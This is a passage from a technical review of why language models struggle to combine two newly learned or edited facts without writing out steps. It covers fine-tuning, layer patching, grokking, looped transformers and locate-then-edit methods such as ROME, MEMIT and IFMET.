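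With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the models took about 10 or 11 epochs to memorise the facts. In the successful runs, the models needed roughly 5 or 6 more epochs before they could use the facts. When all the weights were trained, memorising took 2 or 3 epochs and the further delay was between 2 and 6 epochs.

These delays exclude the runs that never succeeded. By the last epoch, models trained with LoRA answered only 30% to 33% of the two-hop questions, compared with 30% to 61% for models trained with full fine-tuning.

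Some of the successes may not involve combining facts. Fine-tuning on two facts trains a model to give only two answers, such as "IGFBP3" and "mecasermin". The two-hop question asks for a drug, as one of the training questions did, so the model could answer "mecasermin" without combining the facts. Longer training might strengthen this tendency, which would look like a delay in learning to use the facts. The much lower scores after training on 1,000 facts are consistent with this explanation, so they are a better measure of how well the models combine facts.

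### Self-patching

Dai and colleagues next looked for signs that a model held the necessary information but kept it in the wrong layers. Their method, self-patching, works as follows:

1. Give the model the two-hop question and save its hidden states at the name that starts the chain, such as "embryo", after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but replace the state at that name after one layer with the state saved from another.
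3. Let the model finish, and check its answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The method resembles Biran and colleagues' back-patching, but it also moves states from early layers to later ones. Because the state comes from the same question, the method gives the model no new facts. Success suggests that the model already had the information it needed but failed to use it.

The table shows the percentage of two-hop questions that each model answered correctly, with and without self-patching, after learning 1,000 facts.

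| Model | Biomedical, unpatched | Biomedical, best pair | Academic, unpatched | Academic, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 54.2 | 5.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 50.4 | 6.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.2 | 31.6 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6 | 40.4 | 6.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 45.8 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

As with back-patching, the patching scores are upper bounds, because the researchers counted a question as correct if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so there were 784 possible pairs for each question.

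To test how much any disturbance would help, the researchers inserted states from unrelated questions. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the biomedical questions from 12.4% to 19.4%, far below the 50.4% it reached with states from the same question. But the control tried each layer once instead of searching all pairs of layers, so it had 28 chances to produce a correct answer rather than 784. It therefore probably understates how many of the answers behind the 50.4% score were correct by chance.

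Comparing positions in the question gives more convincing evidence. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised its two facts but couldn't use them, patching the hidden states at the name that starts the chain recovered the answer 64% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token. The hidden states at the name therefore seem to contain useful information, even if the 64% recovery rate is too high.

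The useful information was also present when the model answered a question about a single fact. On Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers inserted the state from the question about the first fact into the model's processing of the two-hop question, and mostly the same pairs of layers worked as before.

### Information in the wrong layers

Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores new facts where they are easiest to recall, often in early or late layers, while multi-hop reasoning happens in the middle ones. They call this knowledge–circuit misalignment. In their experiments, the most useful states came from early or late layers and helped when inserted into middle layers, but never when inserted near the end of the network.

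The late states fit Biran and colleagues' account, in which a model retrieves the bridge entity too late to use it. The early states are harder to explain this way, because copying an early state into a middle layer skips the processing in between. The early state must already contain the information. Perhaps the skipped layers normally overwrite it or change it into a form that the middle layers can't use.

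Patching during training gave similar results. Before a model had memorised the facts, patching rarely helped. In 26 runs, Llama 3.1 8B eventually learned to use its facts. At the moment of memorisation, patching some pair of layers already fully restored the answer in 73% of these runs, while the unpatched model answered correctly in 12%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 63% and 5%, from 43 runs.

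More pairs worked as training went on. In the successful runs the model eventually needed no patching, but in the others progress stopped. Dai and colleagues suggest that training stops too soon to move the information. Once a model can reproduce its facts, the loss is almost zero, so further training changes little inside the model.

### Training the middle layers to match

If that diagnosis is right, extra pressure on the middle layers should help. Dai and colleagues supplied it with layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), which trains the hidden state in a middle layer to resemble the one in a later layer:

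L = L_CE + λ · ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

L_CE is the ordinary loss for recalling the single facts. The researchers average the added term over the tokens of the name at the start of the chain, and λ sets its weight. They treat h_late as fixed, so training moves the middle state towards the late one and not the reverse. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the middle state is from layer 18 and the late one is from layer 27. The training includes no two-hop questions, and the finished model needs no patching.

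LRSD improved two-hop accuracy on the biomedical facts in all four models tested. The table gives accuracies in percent, each averaged over three runs.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LRSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 15.7 |

Recall of the single facts stayed at about 98% or higher. The researchers chose the pair of layers partly based on one of the Qwen2.5-3B runs in the table, which may inflate that model's result. They used the same relative depths for the other three models without further tuning.

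Some of the trial runs on Qwen2.5-3B support the diagnosis. Applying the same method to the tokens just before the name brought no gain, and matching two late layers brought only a small one. However, training layer 18 to match layer 11 gave an accuracy of 15.9%, almost as good as training it to match layer 27, so the benefit doesn't depend on bringing information back from a late layer. The method is also sensitive to the choice of layer. Training layer 18 to match layer 9 reduced recall of the single facts to 26%.

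LRSD nearly eliminated the difference between the two layers, as it was designed to do. On the two-hop questions, the difference, as measured in the formula, fell from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001. The models still got more than four-fifths of the questions wrong, so misalignment between these two layers can explain only a small part of the failure. The right pair of layers may vary from one fact to another, or much of the apparent gain from self-patching may come from trying so many pairs.

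The improvement also doesn't seem to extend to replacing facts a model already knows. On first-hop edits, Shi got 11% to 25% with LRSD across three models, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning.

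## Transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts

Fine-tuning experiments start from a model whose original training outsiders can rarely inspect. If the model can't combine two new facts, it may lack the ability, or it may have learned to combine only facts that its training text combined. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by training a small transformer from scratch on facts about an artificial world. They write every fact and two-hop question the model sees, so they can withhold particular combinations and examine the model at any stage of training.

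Training from scratch on artificial facts makes these experiments less realistic. In most of them, each entity or relation is a single meaningless token, a two-hop question is three tokens long, and the model has about eight layers and was not trained on any sentences.

### Training long after the facts are memorised

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities, using 200 relations. Each entity was the subject of 20 facts with randomly chosen objects. A two-hop question (h, r₁, r₂) gives a starting entity h and two relations. The answer is the entity t for which (h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) are both facts, where b is the bridge entity.

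The researchers set aside a random 5% of the 40,000 facts. The training data stated every fact individually, but its two-hop questions used only the other 95%. In this report, "practised" facts are those in the 95%, and "isolated" facts are those the model saw only on their own.

In the main run, the training data included about 270,000 two-hop questions, a little over a third of those that can be made from the practised facts. After 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of the training examples right but at most 9.2% of the unseen questions about practised facts, so it had mostly memorised its answers. When the researchers kept training on the same data for about 50 times as long, accuracy on the unseen questions rose to almost 100%. This late change from memorising to generalising is called grokking. But on questions where both facts were isolated, accuracy was still zero after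 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the late change by how much each solution has to store. To memorise everything, the model must store the 40,000 facts and about 270,000 two-hop answers. To combine facts, it needs at most two copies of each fact, one for each hop, or 80,000 in total. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, favours the solution that stores less. If this is right, grokking should come earlier with stronger weight decay, and also with more two-hop questions per fact, because there is then more to memorise. Both changes did bring it forward. With 18 two-hop questions per practised fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more facts while keeping the ratio of questions to facts fixed made no difference.

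Patching and the logit lens showed that the trained model's first five layers look up the first fact and hold the bridge entity at the position of r₁. The last three layers combine it with r₂ to look up the answer. Before grokking, the logit lens could already decode the bridge entity at that position, but replacing the state there hardly affected the answer, so the model was not yet making much use of it.

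This circuit works only if the upper layers hold the second fact. Training on two-hop questions puts copies of the facts used in those questions there, but nothing in training encourages the model to copy isolated facts. When both facts were isolated, the model still found the right bridge entity in layer 5 but couldn't complete the second lookup. Biran and colleagues inferred a similar problem in pretrained models, where back-patching repaired some failures.

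The model did better when Wang and colleagues trained it to compare attributes, such as two people's ages, which doesn't require a second copy of the facts. It looked up both values at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones, and this worked for isolated facts too. Similarly, in Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 was good at adding two recalled numbers but poor at using the sum for another lookup.

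### Which of the two facts matters

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses the same kind of world but also tests questions that combine a practised fact with an isolated one. In the labels below, I stands for a practised ("in-distribution") fact and O for an isolated ("out-of-distribution") one. The first letter refers to the first hop.

| Test | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy | Closest kind of edit |
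|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | 100% | None |
| OI | Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | First-hop edit |
| IO | Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% | Second-hop edit |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | Edits to both facts |

The model can therefore use an isolated fact in the first hop but not in the second. The first-hop ability appeared last, after the model could answer unseen questions about practised facts. Training lasted 3.5 million steps, so the second-hop failures are unlikely to be due to too little training.

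#### Why an isolated first fact works

The researchers tested whether the model represents an entity in the same way whichever fact leads to it. In the Lennon example, they would ask for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and replace the layer-5 state that represents Lennon with the state from a different fact about him, such as that he is Sean Lennon's father. If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should still be Yoko Ono.

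Early in training, the replacement usually gave a wrong answer. States from practised facts became interchangeable first, at about the time the model began to answer unseen II questions. States from isolated facts followed later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. The timing suggests that an isolated first fact becomes useful once it produces the same internal representation of Lennon as the practised facts do, because the upper layers can already use that representation.

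#### Why an isolated second fact fails

When the model recalls a single fact from the input "John Lennon, spouse", the lower layers retrieve Yoko Ono by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert her representation into an output. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive a representation of Lennon and have to retrieve his spouse, which they are never trained to do when the marriage is only stated on its own.

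The researchers checked this by testing how simple the upper layers' work is. They fitted a linear map W from the hidden state at layer ℓ to the state at the last layer, both at the position of the last relation:

h_last ≈ W h_ℓ

For single facts, a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final state almost perfectly on held-out examples, but it did much worse on two-hop questions. A linear map can translate an object that the model has already found, but apparently can't find a new one.

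They also blocked attention between the last relation and the token before it, three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking it in layers 6 to 8 did little harm, because the model had already used the subject. For two-hop questions, the same block reduced accuracy almost to zero. Both tests indicate that the upper layers perform the second lookup and that training on single facts doesn't teach it.

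### What this predicts for edits

An edited fact resembles an isolated one, because the model has learned it but has not been trained to combine it with others. The Cobain edit is the OI case. Cobain's marriage is an older fact that the original training may have used as the second step, so the model should usually answer "Courtney Love". The edit that marries Lennon to Marie Curie is the IO case, so the model should fail.

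Two studies fit this prediction. In the study of rank-one editing by He, Chen and colleagues, models got more questions right after first-hop edits. In the fine-tuning experiments by Balesni and colleagues, models sometimes combined an invented first fact with a familiar second one but never combined two invented facts. Shi's fine-tuned models did better after second-hop edits, but they could answer correctly by repeating the new name. This shortcut wouldn't work in the artificial world, where 2,000 facts are isolated and no single new name is an obvious guess.

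The 80% for OI questions probably overestimates performance on first-hop edits, because an isolated fact has no old answer to compete with. The model also learned its isolated facts alongside all the others, whereas an edit is made after training.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, took models that had already grokked and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts and the two-hop questions that the old facts support. These models shared weights between layers, which lets a model learn to use isolated facts in either hop, but they could use a new fact straight away only in the first hop. When a question required a new fact in the second hop, they found the correct bridge entity but not the answer. The researchers conclude that the models would need either another long period of grokking or many more training examples that use the new facts. Both are unattractive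 ways to correct a single fact.

The same study casts doubt on grokking as evidence of reasoning. When He and colleagues added two-hop questions that used the isolated facts for both hops, the model developed the same internal route in 0.3 million steps instead of more than a million. When the added questions used the isolated facts only for the second hop, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge entity didn't appear in the middle layers. This model could memorise new facts but not combine them. A high score on the original test therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has a circuit that works for new facts.

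### Giving the upper layers what they lack

If the upper layers have never learned to look up isolated facts, teaching them directly should help. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tests this by collecting the layer-5 states that represented each entity and relation in the practised questions. It uses these states to express each isolated fact, feeds them into layer 6, and trains layers 6 to 8 to output the object. This training included no two-hop questions about the isolated facts. After 7,750 steps, which took less than an hour compared with 263 hours for the main training, the model did substantially better on IO and OO questions.

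This supports their diagnosis, but the method isn't easy to apply elsewhere because it depends on knowing where the bridge entity forms, which is much clearer in an eight-layer model trained on one task than in a commercial one. The repair can also be delicate. A variant that fed ordinary token embeddings into layer 5 raised accuracy on IO questions to nearly 100% but lowered accuracy on OI questions to about 6%.

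Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the training data. They added a copy of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved its subject and relation to the positions used for the second hop. These copies raised an ordinary eight-layer transformer's accuracy on questions about two isolated facts from near zero to 100%.

The practised facts had to appear in the new format too. Repeating only the isolated facts in that format didn't work, and neither did training without the two-hop questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new format to the rule for combining facts, so the model can apply that rule to isolated facts in the same format.

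The main result comes from a small, dense world with 200 entities and 20 relations. In the full-sized world, accuracy rose but hadn't reached 100% when training ended. Repeating only some of the isolated facts gave partial success in the small world and none in the full-sized one. If the same holds for editing, the method would have to cover every fact that might be needed.

### Using the same weights twice

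A model wouldn't need a second copy of each fact if its upper layers had the same weights as its lower ones. Wang and colleagues tried this by making layers 5 to 8 identical to layers 1 to 4. The model learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than practised ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the following accuracies, in percent, for models with shared weights:

| Model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
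|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, artificial | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama style, artificial | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama style, Wikidata | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The OO column shows that sharing weights does not fully solve the problem. Depth also matters, since a four-layer model reached only about 10% on OO questions. For comparison, the study cites earlier work in which a model trained to write out the bridge entity reached nearly 100%.

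Sharing weights also changes how the model represents the bridge entity. The researchers compared the entity's layer-5 state in a two-hop question with its layer-1 state when its own token was the input. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, about 0 for unrelated ones) rose from roughly 0 to 0.81. Because the same weights process both states, training makes the two states more alike.

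#### More loops and longer chains

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ran a block of four layers up to eight times in a single pass. When the block ran only once, the model never answered questions about two isolated facts, and neither did an ordinary eight-layer model. The looped model learned to do so in about 7,000 epochs when the block ran twice, and in about 2,000 when it ran four times. It first memorised the training data, then generalised to unseen questions about practised facts, and finally to questions about isolated ones.

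They also tested whether extra loops let a model follow chains longer than any in its training. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops, and it could follow chains of up to 24 hops when given more loops during testing. These longer chains used practised facts, so following them is a different ability from using isolated facts.

Too many loops made the answers worse. With more loops, the correct answer's lead over its closest rival grew and then shrank, which the researchers call overthinking. The results also depended on the starting weights. With the usual random ones, extra loops helped in some runs and had no effect or did harm in others.

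An earlier version of the experiment seemed even more impressive because models trained on up to 40 hops appeared to solve problems with 80. Patching showed that their answers depended mainly on the last few relations. Several subjects could share an object in that world, so a long series of relations could lead many starting points to the same answer. Kohli and colleagues had introduced this shortcut without noticing, despite having full control of the data. They removed it by rebuilding the world so that each relation matched every subject to a different object.

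*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that each loop updates every position in the text at once, so the number of loops can differ from the number of hops. We therefore can't read the length of a model's reasoning directly from its loop count.

### When the bridge entity is readable but hard to use

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave looped models a harder test. In the earlier experiments, practised and isolated facts involved the same entities, so an entity in an isolated fact had usually served as a bridge elsewhere. Fu and colleagues built two worlds of 500 entities each that shared relations but no entities. The model learned all the single facts from both worlds but trained on two-hop questions only from the first. This is closer to learning about an invented person than to an edit that links "Imagine" to someone as famous as Cobain.

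An ordinary looped model correctly answered 71.1% of unseen questions about the first world and 8.3% about the second. Both loops used the same weights, so missing copies of facts can't explain the failures. The model had also found the correct bridge entity by the end of the first loop, when the logit lens gave it a probability of nearly 1 in both worlds.

The trouble was that the bridge entity's hidden state only partly resembled its token embedding, the vector that enters the first layer when the model reads the name. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second. The model had learned its facts from token embeddings, but the second loop had to look up a fact from this hidden state.

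The researchers tested this without any further training. Between the two loops, they mixed the hidden state h with the embedding e of whichever entity the logit lens ranked first:

h ← (1 − α) h + α · norm(e)

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy approached 100% on both worlds. The model had stored all the facts it needed, and changing one vector was enough for it to use them.

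This result matters for experiments that look for the bridge entity inside a model. The logit lens can show that a state would produce the entity's name, but later layers may still be unable to use that state as the subject of another fact. Balesni and colleagues suspected such a mismatch in their fine-tuned models. In the looped model, correcting the mismatch removed nearly all of the failures.

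DiscoLoop builds the correction into the network. After each loop except the last, it converts the hidden state into probabilities over all tokens, averages the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to the hidden state. This resembles writing down the bridge entity and reading it back, but it happens within a single pass and keeps the original hidden state.

DiscoLoop answered nearly all two-hop questions about both worlds. When Fu and colleagues phrased the facts and questions in simple English, it still got about 95% right on the second world. On three-hop questions about that world, it reached about 65%, while the ordinary looped model stayed near zero. They also trained 440-million-parameter language models on real text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 over seven standard benchmarks, a modest gain over an ordinary looped model's 49.3. These benchmarks don't isolate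 the ability to combine stored facts.

### Correct answers without two steps

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a much simpler way to get correct answers. They trained models on single facts and added examples in which each bridge entity was both the input and the output, such as "John Lennon → John Lennon". These "identity bridge" examples add no information about the world. In the simplest version of the task, the models answered two-hop questions almost perfectly, even though the training data included none.

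However, the models don't seem to have reasoned in two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified network that adds up the embeddings of the input tokens and converts the sum into scores for the possible outputs:

scores(X) = (Σ E_x) W_proj

Each token x in the question X therefore contributes its own row of scores. The relation "spouse" raises the scores of all possible spouses. Only "Imagine" can distinguish Yoko Ono from the others, so its row must already give her a higher score than them.

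The identity bridge creates that lean. It trains the network to favour "John Lennon" in Lennon's row, while the fact about his marriage trains it to favour "Yoko Ono" in the same row. The network must also learn that "Imagine" goes with Lennon. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that reuse patterns, so the row for "Imagine" takes on Lennon's whole pattern, including the preference for Ono. For the simplest task, the researchers proved that this network gets every two-hop question right with the identity bridge and every one wrong without it.

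The shortcut becomes less reliable as the task grows. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, accuracy fell steadily in both the simplified network and GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma-style transformers. When Venuto and Venuto adapted the identity bridge to their own task, which has 20 relations in each hop, accuracy was zero. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights helped Lin and colleagues' GPT-2 models on the harder tasks. In those models, the state for the first hop also moved closer to the state for the bridge entity, which looks more like real two-step reasoning.

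A direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono could form even if no document mentions them together. The SOCRATES filter wouldn't catch such a link, and an edit to one of the two facts could leave the link intact.

How often such links form in large language models is uncertain. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on individual real-world facts, then tested them on prompts that left out the first relation, such as one about the city where a novel "was born". The probability of the author's birthplace rose in cases where the model had newly learned to answer the full two-hop question. They interpret this rise as evidence of a direct link. But a model could also process the odd prompt as a question about the author, in which case it might still be using the bridge entity.

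### Closer to ordinary text

The Wikidata results for shared weights come from unusually favourable data. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, grokking requires more than about 5.4 two-hop training questions per fact, but a standard collection of real multi-hop questions has about 0.5. The researchers therefore selected a dense part of Wikidata around 100 well-connected people and trained on 7.2 questions per fact. Training probably provides much less practice with most real facts, particularly obscure ones.

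Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, replaced the symbols with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. They trained GPT-2 models on everyone's biography, but included two-hop statements, such as when someone's friend was born, for only some of the people. They tried nine ways of presenting the extra material. Accuracy on two-hop questions was at most 76% for people who had appeared in two-hop statements and at most 2% for everyone else, although the best-performing model recalled 82% of the single facts about the second group.

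Even the 76% accuracy may not be evidence of reasoning. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable rule. On their own, statements that named the friend left accuracy at 2%. The models did better when the statements left out the friend's name, as the test questions did.

There is less evidence about training on ordinary text. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that Kohli and colleagues' results don't establish whether the benefits of looping extend to natural-language reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* tested general-purpose pretraining with a simple two-hop question about years of birth. Latent two-hop reasoning began to appear only in the largest runs, with eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Even in those runs, most of the advantage over guessing disappeared with 500 tokens of background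 text. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did much better than guessing on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, so either scale or more varied training must eventually help, but the artificial experiments can't show which.

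## Editing chosen layers: why the position of the changed fact matters

In transformers trained from scratch, a fact learned on its own usually worked as the first step of a two-hop question but failed as the second. Locate-then-edit methods produce the same pattern in pretrained models, and their formulas show why. They write a new fact into a few layers, where the model retrieves it when it reads the subject's name. When the new fact is the second step, the question doesn't name its subject, so the model may never retrieve it.

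### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) together with causal tracing, the method they used to decide where to edit. Causal tracing takes three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every hidden state.
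2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as they enter the network, so the model usually gets the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that state is the amount by which restoring it makes the right answer more likely:

IE = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

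Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues infer that when the model processes the end of the subject's name, MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about it, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

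ROME edits to GPT-2 XL worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, which is also where causal tracing had located the facts. This match may not be general, since the subtitle of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) refers to "surprising differences" between locating facts this way and editing them. A more basic limitation for multi-hop questions is that every prompt in the tracing experiment names its subject, so the experiment couldn't reveal where a model looks up a fact about a subject it has to work out first.

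### Writing a new fact under the subject's name

An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a vector k, called the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. ROME changes only W, in one layer.

Suppose a researcher uses ROME to marry John Lennon to Marie Curie. The key k\* comes from running the model on 50 random snippets of text that end in "John Lennon" and averaging the keys at the last token of his name. The new value v\* comes from a search for a layer output that makes "Marie Curie" likely after a prompt about Lennon's spouse, while hardly changing how the model completes "John Lennon is a". The new matrix is then

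Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text, so C measures which directions are common among ordinary keys. Λ is the scaled difference between the desired output and the current one.

Multiplying the change by any key k gives its effect on the layer's output:

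Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The subject's name triggers the edit because the fraction equals 1 when k is Lennon's key, making the output exactly v\*. When k has little in common with Lennon's key, the fraction is close to 0 and the output barely changes.

The key does not encode the relation. A question about Lennon's birthplace therefore triggers the edit just as a question about his wife does, so v\* must encode the new marriage as well as everything else the layer contributed about him. This probably helps explain why GPT-J, after a ROME edit making Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, so often answered "Steve Jobs" when asked about the founder's college.

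ROME does very well on questions that name the subject. After edits to GPT-J, the new object was more likely than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when Meng and colleagues reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true object was more likely than the new one in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before the edit.

#### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), these are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer as

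Δ = (M − WK\*)K\*ᵀ(C + K\*K\*ᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K\* are the keys of the edited subjects and the columns of M are the desired outputs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main difference from ROME. ROME requires the layer to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the squared error, which lets it balance many new facts against old ones. For a single fact, the formula moves the output a fraction a/(1 + a) of the way to its target, where a = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. The direction of the change and its dependence on the subject's key are the same as in ROME.

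*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects existing knowledge more strongly. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method collects keys K₀ for knowledge that should stay the same and builds a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. It allows only changes of the form ΔP, which don't affect the layer's output for the protected keys because ΔPK₀ = 0. This makes the edit more selective, but the subject's key still has to appear for the edit to work.

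### One edit, two questions

If an edit to layers 3 to 8 changes the fact about Lennon's marriage, we can compare a question that needs that fact for the first hop with one that needs it for the second.

When the model processes "Lennon" in the prompt "The birthplace of John Lennon's spouse is", the edited layers receive a key close to k\* and add information about Marie Curie to the hidden state. Later layers can then retrieve her birthplace, and the model can answer "Warsaw".

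The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" doesn't contain John Lennon's name. When the edited layers process "Imagine", their keys represent the song rather than Lennon, so the edit hardly changes their output. The model identifies Lennon only after those layers have run. If a deeper layer holds a copy of the old fact about his marriage, the model still answers "Yoko Ono".

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, using PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. They used about 300 two-hop questions for each position of the edited fact. After the edits, the model gave the correct new answer to 64.3% of questions when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. Before the edits, it had given the correct old answer to 50.6% and 41.7% respectively, so the two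 groups were not very different in difficulty.

The 2.9% is striking because the correct answer in that group is the name PMET has just written into the model, so the model could have answered correctly just by repeating it.

The same contrast appears in how often GPT-J gave the old answer across all 3,000 MQuAKE cases. Edits at the start of the chain reduced the share of questions it answered this way from 38.4% to 23.6%. Edits at the end reduced it only from 44.3% to 41.9%, so they apparently left most of the old answers unchanged.

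Shi found the same pattern with AlphaEdit on three newer models. The table shows the percentage of two-hop questions the models answered correctly without writing out steps. The last row comes from a separate, larger set of 213 questions in which an unedited fact follows the edited one.

| Edited fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 58 | 30 | 39 |
| Second only | 9 | 6 | 12 |
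| Both | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| First, larger set | 53 | 46 | 48 |

The larger set is the better guide to first-hop edits, because the first row covers only 23 questions for Llama. With their original facts, the three models answered 54%, 51% and 52% of the same chains. A fact that AlphaEdit wrote can therefore serve as a first step almost as well as one the model learned in training. The scoring was equally lenient for edited and original facts.

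This also explains the conflicting results on which position is harder. A fine-tuned model can get second-hop edits right by repeating the new name. AlphaEdit ties the name to its subject, so repetition doesn't help, and the model rarely gets these questions right any other way. On the ordinary mix of two-hop questions, AlphaEdit averaged 19%, 10% and 14%. These averages are low largely because most MQuAKE questions involve a second-hop edit, not because the model is generally unable to combine facts.

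### Editing the deeper layers as well

If a model uses its deeper layers to look up facts about subjects the question doesn't name, an editor could write the new fact into those layers too. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called IFMET to do this, after studying how unedited GPT-J, a 28-layer model, answers two-hop questions.

At the last token of a question, the logit lens showed the bridge entity most strongly in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. The researchers then altered the hidden state at that token so that the bridge entity no longer stood out in the lens output. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated word in the same way had no noticeable effect. When the question named the subject directly, no bridge-entity peak appeared before the answer.

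They also removed the bridge entity from the output of individual MLP layers and found a weaker signal for the answer in layers 17 to 21. They conclude that these layers use the bridge entity to retrieve the answer. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. They altered a layer's output and then measured the answer in that same output, so the result can't show what the layer did with its input. A more direct test is to write the new fact into these layers and see whether that helps.

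IFMET edits the model in two stages. Take an edit that moves Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford.

1. Using the prompt "The capital city of Spain is", it applies PMET to layers 3 to 8 at the last token of "Spain".
2. It finds a fact that leads to Spain, such as that Barcelona is in Spain, and builds the prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". It then applies PMET to layers 16 to 20 at the last token of that prompt.

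By layer 16, the state at the final "is" should contain the bridge entity, Spain, and the request for a capital. Ideally, the key there would be similar whether the question identifies Spain through Barcelona or through Pablo Picasso's citizenship, so one edit would work for both.

The table shows how often, as a percentage, GPT-J gave the new answer to MQuAKE questions of two to four hops without writing out the steps. The unedited model's score shows how often it gave the "new" answer without any edits. The groups are not cleanly separated, because many chains contain several edits.

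| Position of the edits | Questions | Unedited | PMET | IFMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | 1,824 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 20.2 |
| Middle | 390 | 16.9 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| End | 786 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 33.4 |

When the edited fact was the last in the chain, PMET did no better than the unedited model. IFMET raised accuracy on these questions fivefold, as expected if the model looks up later facts in deeper layers. It didn't help when the edited fact was in the middle. The question leaves the edited fact's subject unstated in both cases, but with a middle edit the model must also use the new object to look up another fact. IFMET's second stage of editing therefore seems to be much better at making the model output a new name than at letting it use that name in a further step. When the model wrote out its reasoning steps, average accuracy over all questions was 17.0% with PMET and 31.0% with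 IFMET.

#### Depth or extra practice?

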